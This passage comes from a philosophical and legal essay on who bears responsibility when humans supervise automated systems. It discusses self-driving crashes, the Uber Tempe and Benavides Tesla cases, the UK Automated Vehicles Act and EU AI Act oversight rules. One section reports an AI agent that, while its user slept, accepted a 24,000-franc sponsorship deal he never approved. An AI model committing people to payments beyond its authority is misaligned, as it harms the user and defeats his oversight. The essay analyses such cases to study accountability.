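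Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept a duty to intervene as long as it leads to fewer accidents than leaving the car to itself, and only for dangers that a driver could reasonably be expected to foresee and avert. But they expect this to be temporary. As cars improve, the remaining dangers will be harder to anticipate, and people may cause more accidents by intervening needlessly than they prevent. Once people typically cannot intervene effectively, a state that still imposed the duty would be blaming them for deaths they had no real chance of preventing. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call this a form of defamation, because the state would be using its authority to tell the public something false about a person.

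The two standards, safety and fairness, can conflict. Suppose that drivers catch 10% of a car's failures and rarely intervene when they shouldn't. A duty to watch the road then prevents some crashes, so it meets the safety standard. But nine out of ten drivers who encounter a failure will miss it, and blaming one of them means blaming someone for what almost anyone would have done. A government could keep the duty because it prevents crashes, without treating every missed failure as negligence.

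A driver whose mind wanders after two uneventful hours has a better excuse than one who puts a plastic doll's head in front of the cabin camera, because the second driver chose to stop supervising. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin acknowledge that drivers may be responsible for their own alertness, and that the law could require them to pull over when it fades, but doubt that this would work. Their argument also applies less to drivers of cars that need frequent correction, since someone whose Level 2 car makes a mistake every week is regularly reminded to watch it.

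Someone still has to compensate the victims. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin worry that making manufacturers pay for every crash could prevent them from developing cars that would save lives. They calculate that even a 5% reduction in accidents would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States. So they would limit manufacturers' liability, but not remove it. A company that knowingly sells a car with a serious defect because fixing it would cost too much should still be liable, as they think Ford was over the Pinto.

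One proposal is for all users of self-driving cars to share the cost of the harm the cars cause, through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps according to how far they travel. The reasoning is that each user exposes other people to a similar small risk, and luck determines whose car hits someone. This separates paying for the harm from being blamed for it, a distinction Nyholm's questions do not make. It would also weaken a careless maker's incentive to improve its cars, unless the insurers could recover their costs from the maker.

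### What acting together requires

Nyholm's account depends on the claim that acting on someone else's goal under their supervision is a way of acting together. Most philosophers of action require more for acting together. For example, two strangers who happen to walk side by side down a street are not taking a walk together, even if each adjusts their pace to avoid bumping into the other.

The best-known theory of what is missing comes from Michael Bratman. Suppose Anna and Ben carry a sofa upstairs. On Bratman's theory, they share an intention if three things are true.

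1. Anna intends that they carry the sofa upstairs, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends to do it by way of the other's intention as well as their own, and through plans that fit together. They can disagree about who goes first, but they have to be willing to find an arrangement that works for both.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Bratman (2022) argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that our ability to plan our own activities over time, with a few additions, is enough to explain how we can act together. Because the theory requires no group mind or special kind of intention, its conditions are among the easier ones for a machine to meet.

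A self-driving car still seems to fail the first condition. It revises its route when the driver takes a wrong turn, but it only has to drive to the grocery store and needs no intention that *they* get there. Critics of Nyholm use this point to argue that a machine can be supervised without being a collaborator. They say that allowing for a boss and a subordinate does not help, because a subordinate who acts together with a boss still has to take part in a shared activity or accept a shared plan. The critics claim only that ordinary uses of automated cars do not require the car to meet Bratman's conditions, not that no machine could meet them.

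Gilbert's *Shared intention and personal intentions* sets a condition that is even harder for a machine to meet. On Gilbert's theory, two parties share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something as a single body. A joint commitment creates obligations, and neither party can normally cancel it alone. If two people are walking together and one turns back without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Gilbert does not require each party to have a matching personal intention, so a car's lack of one would not disqualify it, but the car would have to be able to owe its driver something. A car that leaves the motorway at the wrong exit has broken no commitment to its driver, though its maker may have.

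The child with the rake may not meet these conditions either. Strasser (2024) criticizes philosophers for describing ideal cases and setting conditions so demanding that they exclude children, animals and artificial systems. Strasser proposes a middle category of asymmetric, "quasi-social" joint actions, in which one party has only a minimal form of agency. This category would fit Nyholm's partnerships, which are unequal by design. Bratman's theory leaves some room for it too, since conditions that are sufficient for acting together may not be necessary. But the less a definition of collaboration requires of the machine, the less it helps us determine who is responsible, and the more the answer has to come from facts about the people.

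### Machines as instruments

Nyholm's critics think that the idea of using an instrument explains his cases better. People already use agents that cannot answer for themselves, such as police dogs. The trainer has to prepare the dog for its job and tell the handler about the risks. The handler has to keep it away from bystanders and use it only for suitable work. If the dog bites someone, we can ask which of them failed in these duties without deciding whether the dog was a colleague. The critics would treat the bank robbery the same way, as a case of an adult using a child.

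The critics also apply this idea to unpredictable machines. If nobody can predict what an armed robot will do, whoever sends it into battle acts recklessly and is responsible for the results. If engineers have tested a car thoroughly but cannot rule out a crash, the responsibility of the maker and the user, like that of anyone who takes a known risk, depends on the size of the risk and the care they took. When the risk was small and everyone took proper care, a crash is an accident for which nobody is to blame. The critics deny that this is a responsibility gap, because nobody ought to be blamed.

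This account deals with failures too fast to stop better than Nyholm's does, because it holds people responsible for a decision they had time to consider, even if they were not in control when the harm occurred. A handler who cannot outrun a dog is still responsible for letting it off the lead. Knight Capital's managers could not have stopped the first thousand trades, but they could have required a second person to check the installation.

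The two accounts agree about most cases, and Nyholm's five questions are equally useful for investigating a tool or a partner. The accounts differ more in the expectations they create. People who think of a car as a collaborator may assume that it will notice their mistakes and allow for them, as a human co-driver would. They are less likely to ask what the car is fit for than people who think of it as an instrument.

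### An owner and a maker with no joint project

de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, agrees with Nyholm that cars do not act independently but doubts that this closes the gap. His questions can point to different people. One person may be able to stop the car, another to update it, and a third to observe it, and Nyholm gives no rule for choosing between them. The owner and the maker may not even be on the same side. The owner collaborates with the car to get to the shop, and the maker collaborates with it to provide a service, but the two do not collaborate with each other. We therefore cannot treat them as a team that is jointly responsible for the crash.

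The maker's half of the partnership may include dozens of suppliers and software teams with no clear chain of command. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It leads to what John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want someone punished but nobody deserves it. If the law made a carmaker's senior managers answer for every crash, some of them would take the blame for events that nobody could have foreseen. De Jong points out that if the law instead gave a little blame to everyone involved, the total might not match the harm.

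The lack of a joint project is less of a problem if the car is an instrument. A ladder's maker and its buyer have no joint project either. When a rung breaks, we ask whether the maker tested it and whether the buyer overloaded it, and both may have been at fault. Owners and carmakers can likewise have separate duties towards the people they put at risk. The problem of many hands remains, though, because it concerns evidence and small contributions. In a crash caused by glare, the people who chose the sensors, the people who wrote the warning software and the driver may each have done something slightly unwise, but perhaps nothing that seems to deserve much punishment.

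A retribution gap is less clearly a reason to find someone to blame. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that the desire to punish does not justify punishment when a robot has done harm and there is no clear candidate for blame, and that people should take responsibility for their own vengeful feelings. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) distinguish who can justly be held responsible, whom people are inclined to blame, and what the law should do. De Jong moves between the first two questions when arguing about shares of blame. If each person's share is fair, a shortfall in the total may show only that the harm was much worse than anyone's conduct.

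Another response is to hold the whole group responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a view on which people who act together form a group that literally has intentions of its own. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* considers whether such a group, when it includes AI, could bear the responsibility left over when its members' individual shares don't add up to responsibility for the whole wrong. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is always either a problem of many hands or a problem of collective agency, depending on how we understand AI's agency.

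Taylor (2024) found collective responsibility to be "of limited use" here. Some theories of it do not apply to AI, and others might apply but would not solve the problems that arise when no individual is responsible. A company can pay a fine, for example, but a victim's family may want a person to explain what happened. In a reply about military uses, Wood (2024) objects that someone will almost always have decided to deploy the weapon and will plainly be responsible for what follows. This objection is more plausible for an army, which has a chain of command, than for a car whose maker and owner each made only part of the decision.

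### Recent accounts of co-agency

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) goes further than Nyholm and argues that a person and a machine can form a single agent without sharing consciousness, as long as their goals align, their abilities complement each other, and their interaction is stable. In its example of a flood, drones assess the situation quickly, humans supply moral judgement, and together they depart from a fixed protocol to rescue more people. The humans can still adjust the system and keep control of its goals.

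The paper counts a part as belonging to a joint mind only if it is inseparable from the system's way of processing information and indispensable to it. This is its reply to the obvious objection that a scholar who looks things up on Google would form a joint mind with Google's servers. Few supervisors would meet both conditions. For example, a driver who has stopped watching the road contributes nothing the car needs until something goes wrong. The paper also accepts that the partnership can break down when the AI meets unfamiliar data or the person misunderstands its output. The joint agent may therefore no longer exist when we most need to know who is responsible.

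In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) see agency as arising from relations between people, devices and institutions, and do not look for a single agent. Their example, a composite based on two research projects, is Noah, a child whose careful handwashing during the COVID-19 pandemic has become a compulsion. As part of a study, his family is offered a wristband that estimates his stress from his heart rate and skin. The wristband gives a gentle signal when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy to resist the urge to wash.

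The wristband is meant to return control to Noah, but it could also make him dependent on it, or lead his family to avoid every situation that sets it off. His therapists cannot fully check how it processes its data, and the engineers do not see how he is getting on at school. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility belongs to the whole network and that nobody can divide it among the parties in advance. They recognise the risk that therapists, technicians and parents will each assume someone else is responsible. Their guidelines include keeping the design open to revision and ensuring that users can still decide without the device, as pilots practise landing without the autopilot.

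Kropp and Renner's analysis explains why no single person has full control, but individuals can still have particular duties. A technician can be responsible for calibrating the sensor, and a therapist for noticing that Noah has stopped going to parties. They also observe that certain people, never the AI itself, authorise the introduction of an AI system. Before the wristband leaves the clinic, those people could be required to say who will do what.

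Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, starts from the ethics of care, which focuses on who notices a person's needs and responds to them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her six seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Its designers had suppressed emergency braking unless the safety driver stepped in, and the driver was not paying adequate attention. Parks concludes that no one was in a position to recognise the pedestrian's need and respond competently. This may be true of the last six seconds, but the engineers' decision to suppress the braking and Uber's decision to rely on one person's attention instead could both have been changed long before the crash.

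Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses Bratman's theory without claiming that machines can satisfy its conditions. AI agents create a "functional illusion" of cooperation because they adjust to feedback, divide a goal into steps and keep working on it. In response, users trust them and check less. Yao therefore uses Bratman's conditions to diagnose where an apparent partnership broke down.

One of Yao's cases, first reported by the New York Times, concerns Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a corporate sponsorship deal that would cost Heyneman 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not afford it, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

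Yao divides control much as Nyholm does, with the person choosing what to do and the agent choosing how. The sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal, but he had never approved it, so his plan and the agent's did not fit together. Yao would consider holding the developer or the company that deployed the agent liable for letting it commit someone to a large payment without asking. Heyneman would share the liability if he had knowingly let the agent spend money as it chose. If an agent abandons its user's goal and pursues another, Yao says the shared plan has ended and the developer should be liable even without proof of carelessness. A log of the agent's instructions, steps and permissions would help a court tell these situations apart.

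Yao supports this with an analogy to independent contractors. People who hire a contractor are generally not liable for the contractor's methods, but the victim can sue the contractor instead. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so Yao has to pass the liability on to a developer who may never have heard of Heyneman. The better reason to hold the developer liable is that the developer could have built in a spending limit or a request for confirmation, and that reason would apply equally if the agent were only a tool. Heyneman could not supervise a negotiation that took place while he was asleep. If the agent had been made to wait for his approval, he could have read the offer when he woke up and turned it down.

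## Who answers when the supervisor could not have intervened?

Sebastian Heyneman was asleep when his agent accepted the sponsorship deal, so few people would blame him for failing to stop it at that moment. We ordinarily blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Aristotle excused people who acted under force or in ignorance. For example, we wouldn't ordinarily blame a passenger who is thrown into a stranger when a bus brakes, because the passenger couldn't control the fall. Nor would we blame a nurse who unknowingly injects a mislabelled drug, unless a careful nurse would have noticed that something was wrong with the label.

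A supervisor who has less time to intervene than they need does not meet the control condition for responsibility. If the only sign of a failure is a warning 1 second before impact, the car crashes whether or not the driver is paying attention.

If a driver supervising an automated car could not have prevented a crash, we cannot blame them for failing to prevent it, even if they were reading messages. In an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, a man sees an assault from his window and decides not to call the police, unaware that every telephone in the city is out of order. He is not responsible for failing to call them, because he could not have done so, but we can blame him for not trying. Similarly, we can blame the distracted driver for not watching the road, and a fine for using a phone would fit that better than a conviction for causing a death.

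To judge a driver in this way, a court must calculate the time margin for an attentive driver. A distracted driver's own margin may be negative only because they noticed the hazard late, so using it would excuse drivers for looking away. NHTSA applied the attentive-driver standard to the Autopilot crashes when it asked how long such a driver could have seen the hazard.

Complacency weakens the knowledge condition but does not remove it. A complacent supervisor may have plenty of time to intervene but not know that anything is wrong, and ignorance excuses people only when it is reasonable. A driver whose car has stopped at 500 crossings in a row has good evidence that it will stop at the next one. But the driver also knows that the maker requires them to watch because the car sometimes fails. Judging by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument about rare failures, how much blame remains depends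 on how well a conscientious person could have kept watching in the same conditions.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A driver who is too drunk to see a cyclist lacks control and knowledge at the moment of the crash. We blame them anyway, because they chose to drink while they were sober enough to know the danger. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for the idea that a person can be responsible for something they could not prevent at the time if it resulted from an earlier choice they did control.

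Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen roughly where the earlier choice might lead. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas argues that people often could not have. He imagines Jeff, who makes himself obnoxious as a teenager to become popular, and years later is needlessly cruel to employees he is laying off. Jeff seems to deserve blame, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. Someone who agrees to supervise a machine may also be unable to foresee a failure that its engineers did not expect.

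Accepting a supervisor's job also differs from getting drunk before a drive because it is not usually wrong. It becomes wrong if the person is free to refuse and has good reason to think they cannot do the job. A lifeguard who takes the post knowing they can't swim is responsible when a child drowns, even though they can do nothing by then. If the lifeguard swims well but the council has told them to watch two kilometres of beach alone, we would blame the council first.

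The owner of a Level 2 car is often more to blame than an employee for taking on supervision they can't do well, because nobody makes the owner switch the software on, and they can switch it off in fog or when they are tired. Owners are responsible for taking risks they know about, but not for a fault the maker has never disclosed. An employee may have to choose between supervising a machine badly and losing their income, and the employer sets the length of the shift and the number of screens to watch. New employees may also not know how quickly their attention will fade. They learn this within a few weeks, and a supervisor who has twice caught themselves dozing and tells nobody has less of an excuse.

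The same reasoning applies to an employer who assigns one person to watch a reliable machine all day. The employer also made an earlier choice, usually with more information and more alternatives than the supervisor had. Tracing responsibility back to earlier choices therefore often leads past the supervisor to the people who decided that a supervisor would be enough.

### The gap that Matthias and Sparrow described

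In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that tracing can fail for everyone involved. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, because between them they determine its behaviour. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules in response to experiences that neither chose. Neither can predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to be responsible. Matthias added that supervising such a machine may be impossible, because it has information its supervisor lacks, works too fast and depends on too many variables. He did not expect society to give up these machines, so he thought it would have to live with harms for which nobody is responsible.

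Three years later Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. If its programmers warned the army that it might attack the wrong targets, they seem to have done their duty. Also, the more the aircraft decides for itself, the less its actions reflect what they wrote. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death.

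One reply is that the commander accepted a risk, like an officer who fires artillery that may land off target. Sparrow thought this comparison fails as weapons become more autonomous, because the aircraft selects the wrong people rather than missing by accident as a shell does. But the commander knew that the aircraft would select targets without human approval, and both Nyholm and his critics would hold people responsible for using it.

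A machine can be too fast for its supervisor and still be predictable, so speed alone does not create the gap Matthias described. Knight Capital's router, for example, followed old, fixed instructions that an engineer could have read at any time in the previous nine years. Unpredictability is the more serious problem because it affects the designers too. Even so, a maker that releases software in fixed versions can test each version and decide that it does not yet know enough to release it.

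### Meaningful human control

Opponents of autonomous weapons proposed "meaningful human control" as a standard that would prevent such gaps. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. By 2014 the standard was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical basis in 2018. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that people are responsible for what they do when they act through their own way of deciding and it responds to reasons. A driver who would have braked for a child passes this test, unlike one having a seizure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this view into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines.

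- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a way to stop the system, so one that acts too fast for anyone to stop can meet both. An airbag, for example, inflates in a few hundredths of a second. It inflates in a severe crash but not when the car hits a pothole, as its designers and the people in the car want. The engineers who chose the threshold understand how the airbag works and can answer for it.

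Knight's router was also too fast to stop, but it failed the tracking condition. A customer's order already being full was a conclusive reason to stop buying, and the router did not respond to it. It probably failed the tracing condition as well, because the staff running it apparently did not understand what the old code would do. Driving software that holds its speed in fog too thick for its cameras also fails the tracking condition, even if it drives well in clear weather.

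Fischer and Ravizza argue that a person can control a machine without being able to change what it does. In their example, Sally, a learner, steers a car with two sets of controls to the right. If she had tried to go anywhere else, her instructor would have taken over and steered right anyway. Sally still guided the car, though she could not have made it go another way. Engineers can likewise guide an airbag through its design, though none of them could intervene during a crash. A driver who is merely sitting in the car when its software fails has not guided it in this sense.

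Liu and Xu ask for more direct control. For high-risk operations, such as controlling surgical robots, they want AI only to support people, who would make the final decision. If regulators applied that rule to cars, it would forbid automatic emergency braking, which is useful because nobody has to approve it.

Critics often object that the standard is too vague to use. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. The tracking condition in particular does not specify whose reasons count. If a passenger wants a smooth ride and a pedestrian wants the car to brake at the slightest doubt, a car that rarely brakes hard responds well to the passenger's reasons but badly to the pedestrian's.

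Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied in 2020 by ranking reasons according to how closely they are connected to the action. A driver's intention to turn left is very close, the plan to reach work by nine is further away, and society's interest in safe roads is further still. Designers can then state which reasons a car should respond to and which take priority when they conflict. The ranking clarifies the disagreement but does not resolve it, since somebody still has to decide that the pedestrian's safety outweighs the passenger's comfort. This is a reason to leave that decision to legislators, who can at least use the standard to see what they have to decide.

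### The moral crumple zone

Supervisors can get the blame even when someone else had much more control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that this person can end up absorbing the blame when the system fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

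One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape from the reactor. A control-room light went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. They made serious mistakes, but a presidential commission also faulted their training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

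Elish does not claim that a person in a crumple zone is always innocent. Testing the idea fairly requires asking how much control the person had and whether others with more control escaped blame.

### The safety driver in Tempe

The Uber test car in Parks's example killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was the only person in the car. The NTSB found that she spent about a third of the trip looking down at a personal phone, which was streaming a television talent show. Her lawyers later said she was listening to the show, not watching it. She looked up about a second before the impact, too late to avoid it.

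The car's warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for Vasquez to act on. But Herzberg had been visible for longer than that, and Tempe police calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 13 metres short of her. Vasquez would therefore have had time to intervene if she had been watching the road, so she had more control than drivers who get a late warning in fog.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB considered long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have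 expected them. It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and noted that Herzberg, the pedestrian, had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The criminal case was much narrower. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

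Elish's idea fits the outcome better than it fits Vasquez's own conduct. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death, and watching the road was her job. But Uber's managers had months in which they could have kept the second person in the car, checked the recordings or let the car brake by itself. Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. Her conviction for endangerment, which concerns exposing someone to a risk, described her part in the death more closely than a homicide conviction would have.

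### The Benavides verdict

A civil jury can divide the blame between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

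Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims.

The case against Tesla concerned decisions the company had made long before the crash. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main claims were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. The victims' lawyers also argued that the car should have braked for hazards outside its lane.

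Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane might brake for imaginary ones and cause a collision behind it.

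These arguments show that McGee had control, but Tesla may have had some too, since more than one party can be able to prevent the same harm. It is harder to tell whether a different design would have changed what McGee did. Blocking Autopilot on that road might have made him more careful, or he might have reached for the phone anyway. His foot on the accelerator weakens the claim about braking, since drivers generally expect a car to respond to the pedal. The claim about attentiveness is stronger, because a driver who trusts the software may take risks that he would not take without it.

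The outcome also depended on who was hurt. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. Marquette Law School notes that if McGee had sued over his own injuries, the same percentages would have left him with nothing in most states, which bar claims by people who bear most of the fault. A manufacturer that is partly to blame can therefore owe a bystander a large sum but owe the supervisor nothing. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking.

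The trial judge refused to overturn the Benavides verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million without changing the division of fault. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling has been reported as of early December 2026.

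### Immunity for some users in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles part of the question before any crash happens. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control of an authorised self-driving car while it drives itself. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. They must still be fit and qualified to drive, so the immunity does not protect someone who is drunk.

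The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and the transition period, the time allowed for doing so, runs out. It does not cover someone who deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. The user can still be at fault for a parking offence if they choose to walk away from the car.

The Act directly addresses a car that hands over control when it is already in danger. If the car causes an offence that happens only after the user takes over, the user keeps the immunity unless their own driving also contributed by falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A driver who takes control half a second before a collision would therefore have a good defence.

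The fairness of the arrangement will depend on the length of the transition period. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommended almost 9 seconds' notice on average. A period of only 3 seconds would make many users responsible before they understood what was happening on the road. However, under the Act, users keep their immunity after the deadline if the offence results from the car breaching certain safety requirements of its authorisation.

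The company behind an authorised car answers to the regulator for how the car drives, and can be fined or lose its authorisation. Under a separate law from 2018, the insurer must pay the victims of a crash that a self-driving car causes, so they do not have to wait for a court to decide who was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

None of this protects the driver of a Level 2 car, who is still legally driving. The immunity did not take effect when Parliament passed the Act, and British drivers cannot yet use cars in the way it would cover. The government has been aiming to implement the whole scheme in the second half of 2027. The safety principles that will guide authorisation were still a draft in September 2026, according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

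### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system safely. Providers must help supervisors stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

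Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties fall on companies and public bodies. The Act does not make individual supervisors legally responsible for every error they miss, though an employer might still discipline them for missing one.

Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a stop button that works only after the harm has happened should not be enough. But an inspector with a checklist might accept one, which would fit Green's criticism of oversight policies. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained exactly how companies should comply or who the supervisor should be. She writes that some companies have brought back experienced staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors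 may have the competence that the Act requires, but they may not feel free to halt a company's system if they depend on that company for their next assignment.

If Sterz and colleagues are right that the conditions for effective oversight also make a supervisor morally responsible, then a supervisor can fairly take some of the blame when the company fully complies with Article 14. If the company complies only on paper, the supervisor looks just as responsible but could not have prevented the harm.

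These requirements do not apply yet. The Act set a date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but legislators postponed it this year. McClune gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws has until August 2028. Cars largely fall outside Article 14 because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-approval rules.

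### Control in fact and control on paper

A simple test of any of these allocations is whether the harm would have occurred even if the person blamed had done everything their role required. If it probably would have, their power to intervene was only formal.

Under this test, McGee and Vasquez are both to blame, because each would probably have prevented a death by watching the road. Tesla and Uber are also to blame to the extent that better monitoring of drivers would have worked. The Benavides jury's decision to divide the fault is therefore easier to defend than a prosecution that reached only Vasquez. The jury's exact percentages are harder to defend, because nobody can measure how much a different design would have changed McGee's behaviour.

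Britain's immunity closely matches responsibility to actual control while the car is driving itself, since the user has no duty to watch the road and the company decides how the car behaves. After a takeover request, it does so only if the transition period is long enough for an ordinary person to understand the situation. Article 14 may or may not match responsibility to control, depending on whether regulators test supervisors' ability to intervene or only check that they have the controls to do so.

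The rule that a Level 2 driver is always responsible is the clearest case of assuming a power to intervene that may exist only in theory. The rule is reasonable when the driver has enough time to intervene. Otherwise, it is reasonable only if the driver should have switched the software off earlier. It is similarly unreasonable to give an employee 15 seconds to check each decision and then blame them for a mistake that takes 3 minutes to find.

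Courts could require the company that relies on a supervisor to show that an attentive person would have had time to prevent the harm. The company usually holds the logs, knows when its system first detected the problem and chose how much warning to give, while a supervisor who has just been in a crash has none of this information. If the company could not show that there was enough time, it would be responsible for relying on an intervention that nobody could have made, and the supervisor would still be responsible for any careless choice of their own.
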